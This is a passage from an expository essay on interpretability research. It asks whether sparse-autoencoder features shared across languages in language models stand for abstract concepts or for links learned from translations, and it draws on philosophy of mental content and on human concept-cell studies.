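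If this reply is right and a related feature is active instead, the model may still represent what the Serbian and English sentences have in common. But the original feature doesn't respond to its concept in every script, as the invariance claim requires, and a monitor built on that feature alone would still miss the Serbian sentence. Karne leaves open how often such replacements happen. One could find out by listing the features active only on the Serbian version of each missed sentence and checking, on new sentences in all three languages, whether they respond to the same subject.

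## What can be tested on a finished model?

Few people can retrain a large model to see what happens without translations or captions. With only the finished model, researchers can still compare its features with a baseline, change the features and observe the output, or test the model on material that can't have been in the training data. If the training data is public, they can also look for the documents that produced a feature.

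| Test | What a positive result rules out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated or shuffled sentence pairs | Features that are active on nearly any text | Paired data, shared tokens, a shared topic |
| An untrained copy of the model | Overlap that shared tokens would produce in any network | Anything the model learned, including from anchors |
| Removing or swapping features | Features that respond in both languages but do nothing | Any source of a working link, including translations |
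| Tracing to training documents | Little by itself, because the rankings are unreliable | Most explanations, until someone retrains the model |
| Regression on co-occurrence counts | A separately learned link for every pair of words | A few links that aligned two whole languages |
| New words or pictures | Memorized pairs that contain them | Learned links between their familiar parts |

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, recommends first specifying what varies between the inputs, such as language, script or tense. Its last recommended step is to check that a matched feature has the predicted effect in each language.

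### Overlap compared with what?

The usual baseline for feature overlap between translations is the overlap between unrelated sentences in the same two languages. A better-controlled baseline uses the translated sentences themselves but shuffles the pairs, for example by matching an English sentence about an election with a French one about a volcano. Every sentence then appears in both the translated and the shuffled pairs, so differences in style between two sets of sentences can't explain the result.

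Both baselines change the topic along with the meaning. If translations overlap more than shuffled pairs, the shared features may only reflect a common topic, such as elections. A stricter baseline would pair "The mayor sued the newspaper" with the French for "The newspaper sued the mayor". If this pair overlaps as much as a true translation pair, the features reflect what a sentence mentions but not who did what. That would matter much more for the claim that languages share a space of thoughts than for a claim about a bridge feature.

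An untrained network is a different kind of baseline. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. They had a language model label 100 features from each autoencoder, then scored the labels. In the larger models, the random copies scored about as well as the trained models. Scores fell to near chance only in a control where every token received a new random vector each time it appeared.

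A likely reason is that even a random network starts from the same vector wherever the word "bridge" occurs, and its layers may preserve enough of that vector for an autoencoder to find a feature that is correctly labeled "bridge". A good label is therefore weak evidence that a feature reflects anything the model learned. Heap and colleagues did find a measure that distinguished trained networks from random ones. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, while in random ones they kept responding to one or a few.

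These scores concern labels, but the same precaution makes sense for overlap between languages. Translations share names and numerals, so even a random network should show more overlap for them than for unrelated sentences. Leino and Tiedemann found something similar when they compared sentences in an untrained network by cosine similarity. Suppose that overlap in a trained model is 0.40 for translations and 0.13 for unrelated sentences, a gap of 0.27, and that an untrained copy gives 0.20 and 0.12. Matching tokens alone then produce a gap of 0.08, which leaves only 0.19 to attribute to training.

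This comparison removes the direct effect of shared tokens, but it does not remove any links that a model learned from those tokens during training. Gaber and colleagues' models learned such links.

### Does overlap rise because the model understands more?

Anthropic's researchers re-examined their measurements of translated paragraphs and found that overlap rose with the length of the text. Jermyn and Gurnee considered two explanations. The overlap might come largely from noise, such as weak activations or features for a token's position, in which case it would be little evidence of shared meaning. Or the model might build a fuller representation as it processes more text, and that representation might be more similar across languages.

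To decide between noise and a fuller representation as the explanation, Jermyn and Gurnee compared the first sentences of matching English and French paragraphs, then the last sentences. Sentences are about equally long at both ends of a paragraph, so noise should produce similar scores, while a fuller representation should produce more overlap at the end. They found more overlap at the end for matching paragraphs and less for unrelated ones. They took both results as evidence that the model has a richer understanding later in the text, though Anthropic asks readers to treat posts in this series like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting.

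The test makes simple noise an unlikely explanation for the difference between first and last sentences. It doesn't show why overlap rises with length, because a longer text also gives an unreliable feature more chances to be active. Suppose a shared feature is active on half the mentions of its concept, independently in each language. With one mention per text, the probability that it is active in both texts is 0.25 and the probability that it is active in at least one is 0.75, for an overlap of about 0.33. With three mentions, these probabilities are 0.77 and 0.98, so the overlap rises to about 0.78 even though the model's representation of the concept hasn't changed. Comparing single sentences of equal length removes this effect from the test, but the effect could still account for much of the original trend.

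The "richer understanding" may also be only knowledge of the topic. By the end of a paragraph about volcanoes, features for volcanoes may stay active on every sentence. The features of matching paragraphs would then overlap more at the end than at the beginning, and those of unrelated paragraphs less, as the researchers found. Comparing last sentences from different paragraphs on the same topic would show how much of the overlap is specific to what the sentences say. Running each last sentence without the paragraph before it would also help, since closing sentences may differ from opening ones for reasons unrelated to context.

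Either way, the check tests what overlap measures, not how the overlap arose, because a model that learned French from translations could also use context to identify a paragraph's topic.

### Removing what the languages share

If two languages rely on the same features, removing those features should affect both. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) tested this for grammatical categories such as number, gender and tense. The study used two eight-billion-parameter models: Llama 3, whose training text was over 90% English, and Aya 23, designed for 23 languages.

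1. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each model's middle layer, using mostly English text.
2. For each language and category, they trained a simple classifier to read the category from the model's activity, such as whether a noun is plural.
3. They estimated how much each feature influenced the classifier and kept the top 32.
4. They removed every feature that made the top 32 in at least two languages, and tested the classifiers again.

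Up to half of the top features were the same across languages, and one feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark gender. Removing the shared features from Llama 3 lowered the classifiers' average accuracy to 61%, which the researchers describe as near chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered it to 64%, so most of the drop came from a small set of features.

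The weak point is the classifier, which the researchers added and the model doesn't use. The experiment shows that the classifier detects plurality from the same features across languages, but the model might rely on something else when it generates text. Brinkmann and colleagues noticed that some features with a large effect on the classifier had little effect on the model's output.

Their second experiment avoids this problem. While Llama 3 translated sentences among English, French, German and Turkish, they set a single shared feature artificially high or low. This often changed the tense, gender or number of the translation, and rarely changed the other categories. For some categories, one feature wasn't enough. On more natural sentences, the researchers also had to adjust the strength of the change for each category and language, and the model sometimes produced nonsense. So the same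 features affect several languages, but not always to the same degree.

### Moving a concept between prompts

*Patching* means copying a model's activity from one prompt into another to see what information it carries. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) patched activity between translation prompts in Llama 2. Each prompt contained five solved examples and a final word to translate. In one pair, the model had to translate "book" from German to Italian in the first prompt and "lemon" from French to Chinese in the second. They copied the activity at the last token of the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time.

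| Layer at which they copied the activity | Most likely answer to the second prompt |
|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | "Lemon" in Chinese, as if nothing had changed |
| 12 to 16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17 to 31 | "Book" in Italian |

In the middle range, the copied activity changed the language but not the concept. The model must therefore select an output language before it retrieves the concept, at least at this position in the prompt.

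This leaves open whether the concept itself has the same representation in every language. To test that, Dumas and colleagues collected the activity for the word "book" from prompts in five input languages and averaged it. If the activity $z_i$ for each language $i$ is the sum of a common part and a language part, the average keeps the common part intact:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_i = z_{\text{book}} + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{\text{language }i}$$

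The researchers expected that if each language had its own unrelated representation, the model couldn't use an average across languages. When they replaced the activity for the French "lemon" with the average, Llama 2 gave the Chinese word for "book" a higher probability than it did with a single source language. Averaging several prompts in the same languages did not produce a similar increase. The results were similar in six other models, and Llama 2 could also write a definition of a concept from its average.

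This fits a common representation well but doesn't quite exclude separate representations for each language. Suppose German "Buch" and Russian "книга" had separate directions, and the model had learned to map each to the Chinese word for "book". The average would contain both directions at reduced strength, both would make the same Chinese word more likely, and errors particular to one language would partly cancel out.

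The choice of words also matters. The concepts were simple, and the 200 in the definition experiment came from a list of things that can be pictured. Words for such concepts are the most likely to appear in phrasebooks and bilingual dictionaries. Dumas and colleagues mention *Waldeinsamkeit*, German for the feeling of being alone in the woods, as the kind of word they didn't test. It would be a harder test of the paired-data explanation, because most languages have no one-word equivalent and the training data probably contains few direct translations.

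### Features that look shared but can't be swapped

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, looked for features that make Gemma 2 start translating. They varied the source language, the target language and the language of the instructions, and found 22 features that were consistently active in all four combinations. They then doubled each feature's activity or set it to zero, and scored the translations.

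Only one of the 22 recurring features in Gemma 2 clearly behaved as expected. Doubling it improved translation in all 23 combinations of languages on which Nguyen and colleagues later tested it, and removing it made translation worse. The other features had small or inconsistent effects. Gemma 3 also had 22 recurring features, and Nguyen and colleagues again single out one. But their table lists six others that changed quality in the expected direction in all eight tests on the original four combinations, though mostly by smaller amounts. The difference between the singled-out feature and the rest is therefore clearer in Gemma 2.

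Bogdanov and Huang (2026), in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether a feature's activity in one language can stand in for its activity in another. Five models solved school mathematics problems in six languages, and the researchers kept the problems that a model solved correctly in all six. They found the features active in both of two languages, copied the strengths from one solution into the other, and measured how far the prediction of the next token changed. Their main score is

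$$\frac{\overline{\text{KL}}_{\text{cross}}-\overline{\text{KL}}_{\text{same}}}{\text{average number of shared features}}$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the predicted probabilities stay the same and grows as they change. A low score means that the features are interchangeable, or that their strength makes no difference to the output.

In Gemma 3, 87% to 96% of the active features were the same in two languages, depending on the layer, compared with 4% to 6% in Llama 3.2. Yet at the Gemma layer with the most sharing, copying the features' strengths changed the most likely next token 63% of the time. Ten layers later, where sharing was slightly lower, copying them changed it 18% of the time.

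Much of the feature sharing in Gemma seems to depend little on the problem. Bogdanov and Huang report that about 90% of its features were the same even for different problems. In one control, using feature strengths from a different problem disrupted Gemma no more than using those from the same problem in another language. But in most other comparisons the same problem caused less disruption, so shared features usually carry some content. The most consistently shared features responded to punctuation at the end of a sentence or to phrases that introduce an answer.

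The researchers also trained a second kind of autoencoder, with a penalty for representing the same problem differently in different languages. Similarity between languages rose at nearly every layer. The swap score improved in all 25 layers tested in two Qwen models, but in none of the 16 in Gemma and only 14 of the 37 in Llama and Phi. So training can make features look more alike without making them more interchangeable. Because the score is divided by the number of features, it can also improve while the total disruption grows. At one layer of the smaller Qwen model, the new autoencoder scored better even though swaps changed the top prediction 30% of the time instead of 26%.

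Language may not be the only reason swaps fail. Each model wrote its solutions independently, so the German and Russian versions may reach the answer in different ways. With only one solution per language, the same-language control could only pair a solution with itself. Swapping between two separately written English solutions would show how much disruption occurs without a change of language.

A failed intervention is also only weak evidence that nothing is shared. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) points out that changing one position at one layer can miss a signal, because the signal may be at other tokens or spread over several layers.

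### Why a causal effect doesn't reveal its source

Interventions such as the swaps in Claude 3.5 Haiku can show that a feature has the same effect in two languages, but not why the model uses it for both. A learned association should have causal effects too, since a link that didn't affect the output wouldn't have reduced the training loss.

A feature can be multilingual and causally important but still depend heavily on paired data. The translation feature in Gemma 2 works in 23 language combinations, including some without English, so it passes a demanding test of shared function. Yet the model most likely learned it from text that contains translations, since learning to translate would do little to help it predict other text.

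An intervention alone cannot show where a feature came from, because its result depends only on the model's weights and the prompt. If two training histories, one with translations and one without, led to exactly the same weights, every intervention would give the same result in both models. To learn where the feature came from, researchers need evidence about the training data or a case that the data could not have covered.

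### Tracing features to documents

*Influence functions* estimate how a model's behavior would have changed if one document had been missing from its training data. Doing this directly would mean retraining the model once per document. The estimate instead uses the gradient of the loss, which is the change in the weights that would increase the loss fastest. For a training document $z$ and a test text $q$, the influence is

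$$I(z,q)=\nabla L(q)^{\top} H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$$

A positive value means that removing $z$ should make the model worse at predicting $q$. The Hessian matrix $H$ describes how steeply the total loss curves as the weights change. Suppose a model has two weights, the test gradient is (1, 1), and two documents have gradients (2, 0) and (0, 1). If the curvature is 1 for both weights, the documents have influences of 2 and 1. If the curvature for the first weight is 4 instead, the first document's influence drops to 0.5, because the rest of the training data constrains that weight more strongly.

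*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applied this to models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. The researchers took the ten most influential English training passages for two English test texts, then translated the test texts into Korean and Turkish. In the smallest model, the English passages had almost no influence on the translated texts, but their influence grew with model size. Larger models therefore seemed able to use what they had learned from English when writing Korean.

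Influence functions don't show what made the transfer possible, because they describe small changes around the model's final weights. If parallel text had connected English and Korean early in training, an English passage could have a large influence on Korean output by the end, even though the parallel text no longer stood out. The search also started from the English test texts, and starting from the Korean ones might have turned up bilingual pages.

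The same researchers found direct signs of parallel data when the model translated from English to Mandarin. Of the 100 most influential passages, most were English sentences followed by their Mandarin translations. Putting the Mandarin first usually cut the influence by a factor of ten or more. In the example they print, it fell by less, from 0.116 to 0.030, close to the 0.020 for the Mandarin text alone. This suggests that the model learned to produce Mandarin from English partly as a one-way skill. Qorib and colleagues later found much the same by training models.

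Another early study, *How do languages influence each other?* (2023), fine-tuned models on the same examples in several languages, so that each language had an equal chance of appearing among the most influential examples. This design can't show what happens without parallel text.

More recent work raises doubts about the rankings. The mathematics assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, but large models rarely reach one. The Hessian is also too large to compute exactly. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) tested the rankings by training models with and without the sentences relevant to a grammatical pattern or a fact. The study kept the cases that only the full model got right, then checked whether influence functions ranked the removed sentences highly. For the easiest grammatical pattern, up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences were of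 the right kind, compared with at most 35% for facts.

With the most consistent method and a model trained on Wikipedia, only 19% of the top sentences for a fact mentioned both of the things it connects, such as Paris and France. Another 66% mentioned just one. A search for the source of a shared "dog" feature might likewise return pages that contain only "dog" or only "perro", even if the model had learned the link from pages with both. The absence of bilingual pages from the top of the list would then prove little. (The researchers trained each model only once, and the method is sensitive to chance differences between training runs.)

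Researchers can also trace a single component instead of a whole output. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, replace the loss on the test text with a score $f$ for the component, and consider only the weights $\theta_u$ that belong to it:

$$I(z)=-\nabla_{\theta_u}L(z)^{\top}H_u^{-1}\,\nabla_{\theta_u}f$$

Here a positive value means that more training on $z$ should raise the score. They applied this to *induction heads*, components that continue a repeated sequence, in Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. The top documents were highly repetitive, and many were computer markup. Removing the most influential documents, at most 10% of the total, made the heads appear later, and duplicating those documents made them appear sooner. Removing or duplicating random documents had no such effect.

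This is stronger evidence than a ranking because it includes retraining, but Chen and colleagues offer only preliminary examples for sparse autoencoder features. To apply the method to a bridge feature, one could set $f$ to the feature's average activity on Greek sentences about bridges, then check whether parallel pages are more common among the most influential documents than in the full training data. However, the heads eventually reached similar strength with or without the influential documents. If bilingual pages had the same kind of effect, they would determine when sharing appears but not whether it does.

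Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026), in *Copy First, Translate Later*, used a related method on a model with 1.7 billion parameters and nine languages. They added no translations to the training data, though they note that the web text contained some. The model first learned to copy words, and after about 11 billion tokens of training it began translating words that share no tokens with their translations. The researchers wrote parallel text containing words that the model had wrongly copied, and estimated how training on it would affect different layers. They caution that these estimates don't show what would happen if someone changed the data. Finding out requires retraining, which takes a lot of computing. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which traces how models learn grammar, reports using about 5,700 hours of GPU time to check its results this way.

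### Counting how often two words met

A simpler approach is to count. With a model whose training data is public, researchers could take about 1,000 English words and their Spanish translations, and find a feature for each English word. A sharing score $s_i$ for each pair would measure how often the feature is active on Spanish sentences with the translated word, minus how often it is active on Spanish sentences without it. They could then fit

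$$s_i=\beta_0+\beta_1\log(1+c_i)+\beta_2\log n_i+\beta_3\log m_i+\beta_4\,d_i+\varepsilon_i$$

where $c_i$ is the number of training documents that contain both words, $n_i$ and $m_i$ are the numbers that contain each word, $d_i$ measures how similarly the words are spelled, and $\varepsilon_i$ is what the other terms leave unexplained. Frequency has to be in the equation because common words meet more often and probably also have more reliable features.

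If the model had learned a separate link for each pair, $\beta_1$ would be positive, and pairs that never appeared together in training would show little sharing. If direct pairing made no difference, $\beta_1$ would be close to zero, and even those pairs would show strong sharing. But a coefficient near zero wouldn't rule out a role for paired data, because the model might have used common word pairs to align the rest, as Conneau and colleagues did with known translations. Counting parallel and code-switched documents separately would make the result easier to interpret.

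This regression is a proposal, but similar work exists for facts. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Kandpal and colleagues in which models answered more accurately when the relevant names had appeared together more often in training. They also cite a later study in which models recalled some facts even though the relevant names had never appeared together, apparently by guessing common answers or drawing on related facts. Such exceptions would be the most interesting cases for languages too.

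### Words and pictures newer than the model

A finished model can be tested on words and photographs that didn't exist when it was trained, because it can't have learned their translations or captions. Researchers have carried out parts of this test. Lindsey and colleagues' translations and the paraphrases in Karne's study of Serbian were new texts made of familiar words. Studdiford and Misra invented new nouns, but they had to train a vector for each one, which changes the finished model slightly.

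For pictures, researchers could use a suspension bridge that opened after the training data ends. The model can't have a feature for that bridge, but a general feature for suspension bridges should be active on a new photograph of it and on a new article about it in Greek. The researchers would need to cover any signs in the photograph and check that no early designs had circulated, since architects often publish pictures years before a bridge opens. A positive result would rule out a memorized caption for this bridge, but not a link the model learned from captioned photographs of other bridges.

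A model can use a new word without further training if the prompt explains it. One could describe an imaginary boat in English under one invented name and in Japanese under another, then check whether later mentions of the two names activate the same features. A second imaginary boat with different properties would show whether those features stand for the first boat in particular or for boats in general. If the two names activated the same features, the model couldn't have relied on a link between the names learned in training. It could still have relied on links between "boat", "oar" and "sail" and their Japanese equivalents, which have surely appeared together in its training data.

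An unusual script would remove some of these familiar forms. Korean in Greek letters, for example, is probably so rare that few of its spellings appeared beside an English translation. The researchers would first have to have the model translate each sentence and keep only those it translates correctly, since a feature might otherwise stay inactive just because the model can't decode the spelling. Even then, the model might convert the spelling back to ordinary Korean in its early layers and use links it had already learned from translations.

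## Is a feature learned from paired data any less a concept?

Almost no test of a model trained on the web can rule out that translations or captions taught it the links between familiar words and pictures. How much this matters depends on whether a feature learned this way can still stand for a concept. A link formed by association can also be abstract if it extends beyond the examples that taught it. A child who learns "dog" from a parent pointing at one spaniel has learned from a pair, and soon applies the word to terriers. Some abstraction may start this way in models too. In the models trained by Rooryck and colleagues, code-switching also improved the alignment of words that had never been inserted into foreign sentences.

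### Dog, or "dog"-or-"perro"?

Philosophers have an older version of this problem, about minds. On the simplest causal theory, a brain state means *dog* because dogs cause it. But a fox in bad light may cause it too. In 1984 Jerry Fodor asked why the state should then mean *dog* rather than *dog or fox*, which would make the response to the fox correct instead of a mistake. Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes a related puzzle. A dog affects the brain only through an image on the retina (or a sound in the ear), so it's unclear why the state means *dog* rather than *retinal image of a dog*.

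A feature that is active on both "dog" and "perro" is more like the retina case than the fox case, because responding to "perro" isn't a mistake. Both words connect the model to dogs, much as retinal images connect the brain to dogs. The feature might represent the animal, or only the two words.

The two readings agree about the words that researchers have already tried. If the feature also responds to the German "Hund", a skeptic can add a third word to the list, but couldn't have predicted the response. Suppose that a new form activates the feature with probability $p$ if it stands for dogs and $q$ if it stands for a list. If $k$ of $n$ new forms activate it, the evidence favors the dog reading by a factor of

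$$\left(\frac{p}{q}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{1-p}{1-q}\right)^{n-k}$$

Features miss some suitable English passages too, so let $p$ be 0.8 rather than 1, and let $q$ be 0.1 to allow for similar spellings and luck. Seven responses to ten new forms then favor the dog reading by about 23,000 to 1, while three responses favor the list by about 73 to 1. (This treats the forms as independent, which "Hund" and the Dutch "hond" are not.)

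New translations are only one kind of evidence. Researchers could also use cases where a word and its meaning come apart.

| Input | If the feature stands for a list of words | If it stands for the concept |
|---|---|---|
| "The animal that barked at the postman" | Inactive | Active |
| "Hot dog" | Active | Inactive or weak |
| German "Gift" (poison), for a feature about presents | Active | Inactive |
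| "It", referring to a dog | Inactive | Active |

The first row is the weakest test, because "barked" often appears near "dog" and could activate the feature by association. The last is the most interesting, because no fixed list can include "it", which refers to a dog in one sentence and a bridge in the next. *Pronouns reactivate conceptual representations in human hippocampal neurons* (2024) reports that, while patients read, neurons that had responded to a particular noun became active again at pronouns referring to it. Testing this in a language model would require a sentence with a second noun that "it" could refer to, since a dog feature might otherwise just stay active after the word "dog".

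### What training selected the feature for

On one view of content, what a state represents depends on its history, so these tests can't settle the matter. A photograph of Judy looks just like one of her identical twin, Trudy, but it is a picture of Judy because she stood in front of the camera. Similarly, two features might respond to the same inputs and still represent different things if one was learned from translated pages and the other from different data.

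The best argument for this view is that it allows for mistakes. If a feature means whatever activates it, it can never respond wrongly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the problem to a mercury thermometer, in which the height of the column depends on air pressure as well as temperature. The thermometer measures temperature because that is its function. Similarly, in *teleosemantic* theories of mind, a state represents what it has the function of indicating, and that function may come from evolution or learning.

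*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) applies the idea to features. It draws on Mollo and Millière's argument that training is a form of selection that gives a model's internal states functions, so these states can be right or wrong. A dog feature's response to a coyote could then be an error.

A skeptic can use the same theory against the invariance claim. If training strengthened a link because "bright" followed "lumineux" on a bilingual page, the link's function is to predict one half of a pair from the other. On this account, the feature represents the pairing.

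But the skeptic's argument covers only a small part of the feature's history, since very little web text is parallel. A dog feature also helps to predict "leash" on English pages and "correa" on Spanish ones, and training would have preserved it for that reason too. Pairs may explain why two words share a direction, but most of the training that gave the direction its function was on pages in one language. The argument is stronger for a feature that is useful only on bilingual pages.

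The history view also has a problem, because selection may be too imprecise to determine what something represents. Suppose rabbits survive because certain neurons make them freeze when a dog appears. Those neurons also respond to things that look like dogs, and Fodor doubted that natural selection alone could determine which of the two they represent. Similarly, a model trained on text has the same loss whether a feature tracks dogs or only how people use words for dogs.

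Fodor also objected to functions acquired by learning, because it is unclear when learning ends and the teacher's intentions seem to decide what was taught. These problems are less serious for models, since training usually stops at a known point and the loss is a formula rather than a teacher with intentions. But the formula doesn't mention dogs, so it doesn't specify that a feature's function is to represent them.

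### What the feature does now

On the other view, content depends on what a state currently responds to and does, and the state's origin is only evidence about that. A thought experiment by Donald Davidson supports this view. Lightning strikes a swamp and happens to produce an exact copy of a living person. This "Swampman" would talk and act like the original, but on a strict history view none of its thoughts would be about anything.

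The equivalent for models is two identical sets of weights with different training histories. On the history view, their features could have different contents, which is awkward for interpretability researchers, who want to know what a feature will do. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) describes a compromise by the philosopher Nicholas Shea. He holds that Swampman's states have no settled content at first but can acquire it as he learns from success and failure. A copied model whose weights never change again could not acquire content this way.

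Beckmann and Queloz combine elements of both views. They consider the Golden Gate Bridge feature comparable to a human concept because it responds to the bridge in many forms, its strongest responses are only to the bridge, and amplifying it changes the model's output. The first point is weaker than they suggest because the multilingual check was so small. They also cite a feature for eyes that is active on descriptions in several languages, on the colon in a typed smiley face, and on code that draws eyes. Few people have written that code beside a translation of "eye". But programmers do label their code, so the test would be worth repeating with every label removed.

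Fodor's own solution, the *asymmetric dependence* theory, is also about the present. On this theory, a state means *dog* if foxes can trigger it only because dogs can, while dogs would still trigger it if foxes couldn't. Fodor insisted that the dependence hold now, not just in the past, because otherwise Pavlov's dogs would be a counterexample. A bell makes them salivate only because food did so first, but salivating isn't a thought about food.

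Researchers could test this by removing the early features that respond to the English word "dog" while the model processes Spanish sentences, and checking whether "perro" still activates the shared feature. They could then remove the early features for "perro" and test "dog" in English sentences. If "perro" depends on the English features but "dog" doesn't depend on the Spanish ones, the shared feature is mainly an English one that Spanish words can also activate. If neither word depends on the other's features, the shared feature is no more English than Spanish.

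Fodor's theory has trouble with the second result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that when many separate routes lead from dogs to a mental state, there is no single route that the others depend on, so the theory assigns the state no meaning. It would therefore assign no meaning to the features that look most multilingual. The experiment is useful even to someone who rejects the theory.

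So under either view, a feature learned from paired data can still be a concept. Where the data came from still matters as evidence, because a link learned from a few pairs is less likely to extend to forms nobody has tested.

### Neurons for Halle Berry

Neuroscientists have faced a similar question about human neurons. Surgeons sometimes implant electrodes in people with severe epilepsy to find where seizures begin, and these electrodes also let researchers record from individual neurons. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, recorded from eight such patients. They first showed each patient about 94 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and objects. In a later session, they showed three to eight different views of whatever had produced a response.

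They recorded 993 *units*, each either one neuron or a few that the electrode couldn't separate. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 responded to different views of the same person or thing. A unit was included in the 51 if it distinguished those views from the other pictures better than it distinguished any of 99 randomly chosen groups. Eight units also responded to the written name and to no other name. One of them responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, and the letters of her name.

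Quian Quiroga and colleagues described such responses as abstract, and wrote that the responses probably came from experiencing different pictures and words in association with the same individual. They evidently saw no conflict between a response being abstract and its being learned by association. It would be strange to deny that someone has a concept of Halle Berry just because they learned her name from a caption.

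Another unit raised the disjunction problem because it responded to the Sydney Opera House, the words "Sydney Opera", and a Baha'i temple. But the patient had identified both buildings as the Opera House, so the natural reading is that the unit stood for the Opera House and the patient mistook the temple for it. Researchers can run the same check on a model by finding a picture of another bridge that activates a Golden Gate Bridge feature and asking the model to name the bridge. If the model calls it the Golden Gate, the feature's response looks like an error. If the model names the bridge correctly, the feature is probably broader than its label.

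### A relative at the Eiffel Tower

Ten years later, Ison, Quian Quiroga and Fried (2015) created such a link themselves in 14 patients, as reported in *Rapid Encoding of New Memories by Individual Neurons in the Human Brain*. They looked for units that responded to one picture, usually of a person, but not to another, usually of a landmark. They then showed the patient an edited image of that person in front of that landmark, and tested the two original pictures again.

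Of 51 responsive units, 21 began to respond to the second picture and responded to it more than to the other pictures. Two or three would be expected by chance. One neuron responded to a member of the patient's family. After the patient saw that person and the Eiffel Tower together once, the neuron's response to the tower rose from 3.6 to 7.6 spikes per second, while its average response to the other landmarks fell.

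Ison and colleagues also timed the responses. Thirteen of the 21 units responded to the new picture about as quickly as to the old one, which suggests that the units themselves had changed their tuning. The other eight responded later to the new picture, as if it had reminded the patient of the old one. A similar distinction might help with models, since a feature could respond to "perro" directly or only after earlier layers had retrieved "dog".

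The first neuron's second response came from pairing, just as a response to Halle Berry's written name presumably did. But her name and photograph stand for one person, while the relative and the Eiffel Tower are two separate things, and we wouldn't say that the neuron represents what those two have in common. Pairs of words can differ in the same way. "Dog" and "perro" name the same animal, while "dog" and "leash" name different things. Knowing that a feature was learned from pairs therefore doesn't tell us which kind of link it is.

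A better guide is whether the system treats the two items as interchangeable. Before learning, a simple classifier could use the activity of the 21 units to tell the two pictures apart 72% of the time, but afterwards only 56%. The patients could surely still tell a relative from a tower, so other neurons must have preserved the difference. Likewise, we can't conclude that a model treats two words as the same from a single feature that responds to both. Swaps between languages, such as those in Claude 3.5 Haiku, test this more directly.

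### What the neuroscientists disagree about

Researchers now call these neurons *concept cells*, and some define the term strictly. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* reserves it for units that respond to exactly one of the pictures shown and also to the matching written name. Of the 314 units that responded to exactly one picture, 86 also responded to the matching name.

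Neurons that respond to two related things are harder cases. Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, describe one that responded to Jennifer Aniston and to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*, but not to the rest of the cast. Another responded to airplanes and to Leslie Nielsen, who starred in *Airplane!*. They think these links come from each patient's experience rather than from general categories, though they admit that the Nielsen neuron could reflect either knowledge of the film or a memory of watching it. In their account, concept cells stand for individual people and things, and associations arise because the groups of cells for two concepts partly overlap.

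On a rival account, some of these neurons respond to faces that look alike. Arruda and Quian Quiroga object that the study supporting this account showed each picture only once, set a low threshold for a response, and found responses that came too late to be part of visual perception. Quian Quiroga helped discover concept cells and so has a stake in the dispute, but a new experiment could test these specific objections.

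*Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses* also tested whether the neurons are tied to particular episodes. Patients learned two different stories about the same person or place. Of the neurons that had initially responded to that person or place, 97% responded similarly whichever story the patient was learning, as one would expect if they stood for the person or place.

In this debate, association partly explains how neurons come to represent concepts. The dispute is about which associations a neuron has, and whether visual similarity explains some of them better. Interpretability researchers could similarly ask whether the forms that activate a feature are names for the same thing, members of a category, or things that often appear together.

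The comparison is limited because these patients had seen faces and buildings, while a model trained only on text has received only words. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) discusses Bender and Koller's argument about an octopus that taps an undersea telegraph cable. The octopus learns to imitate the messages without connecting "coconut" to a coconut. Tapping a second cable that carries Spanish messages wouldn't help it make that connection.

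Captioned photographs might make a feature about coconuts rather than about words, since they link the word "coconut" to something that a coconut caused. The same data confounds a test of whether the feature is invariant across text and images.

### Matching without any pairs

If two languages use their words in similar ways, a model's representations of those words can match without any paired data. One could call this abstraction, because the match depends on each word's relations to many others. On *functional role* theories, a concept's identity depends partly on its relations to other concepts. "Dog" and "perro" would then mean the same thing partly because they play the same role.

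The opposing worry is that such matches are too easy to find. Williams argues that similar structure isn't enough to establish a representation, since almost any structure corresponds to many others. The system must also use the correspondence in a way that explains its success at a task. For example, rats have neurons called place cells, each active in a particular location, and the connections between them reflect which locations are close together. In several models of route planning, the brain uses these connections to find a short path, which would make them a map of the surroundings and not just a pattern that resembles them.

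By this standard, the separate but matching structures that Gaber and colleagues found for two copies of English don't count, because the model couldn't use the match to transfer facts from one copy to the other.

A similar arrangement can work in bilingual people. *The tower that never fell* (Yan, 2026) describes recordings from the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, in four patients who had spoken English and Spanish since early childhood. Only a few percent of the neurons responded alike to a word and its translation, and most responded to different kinds of meaning in the two languages. But words that evoked similar patterns of activity in English also evoked similar patterns in Spanish. The same neurons carried the patterns for both languages, along different directions in their combined activity.

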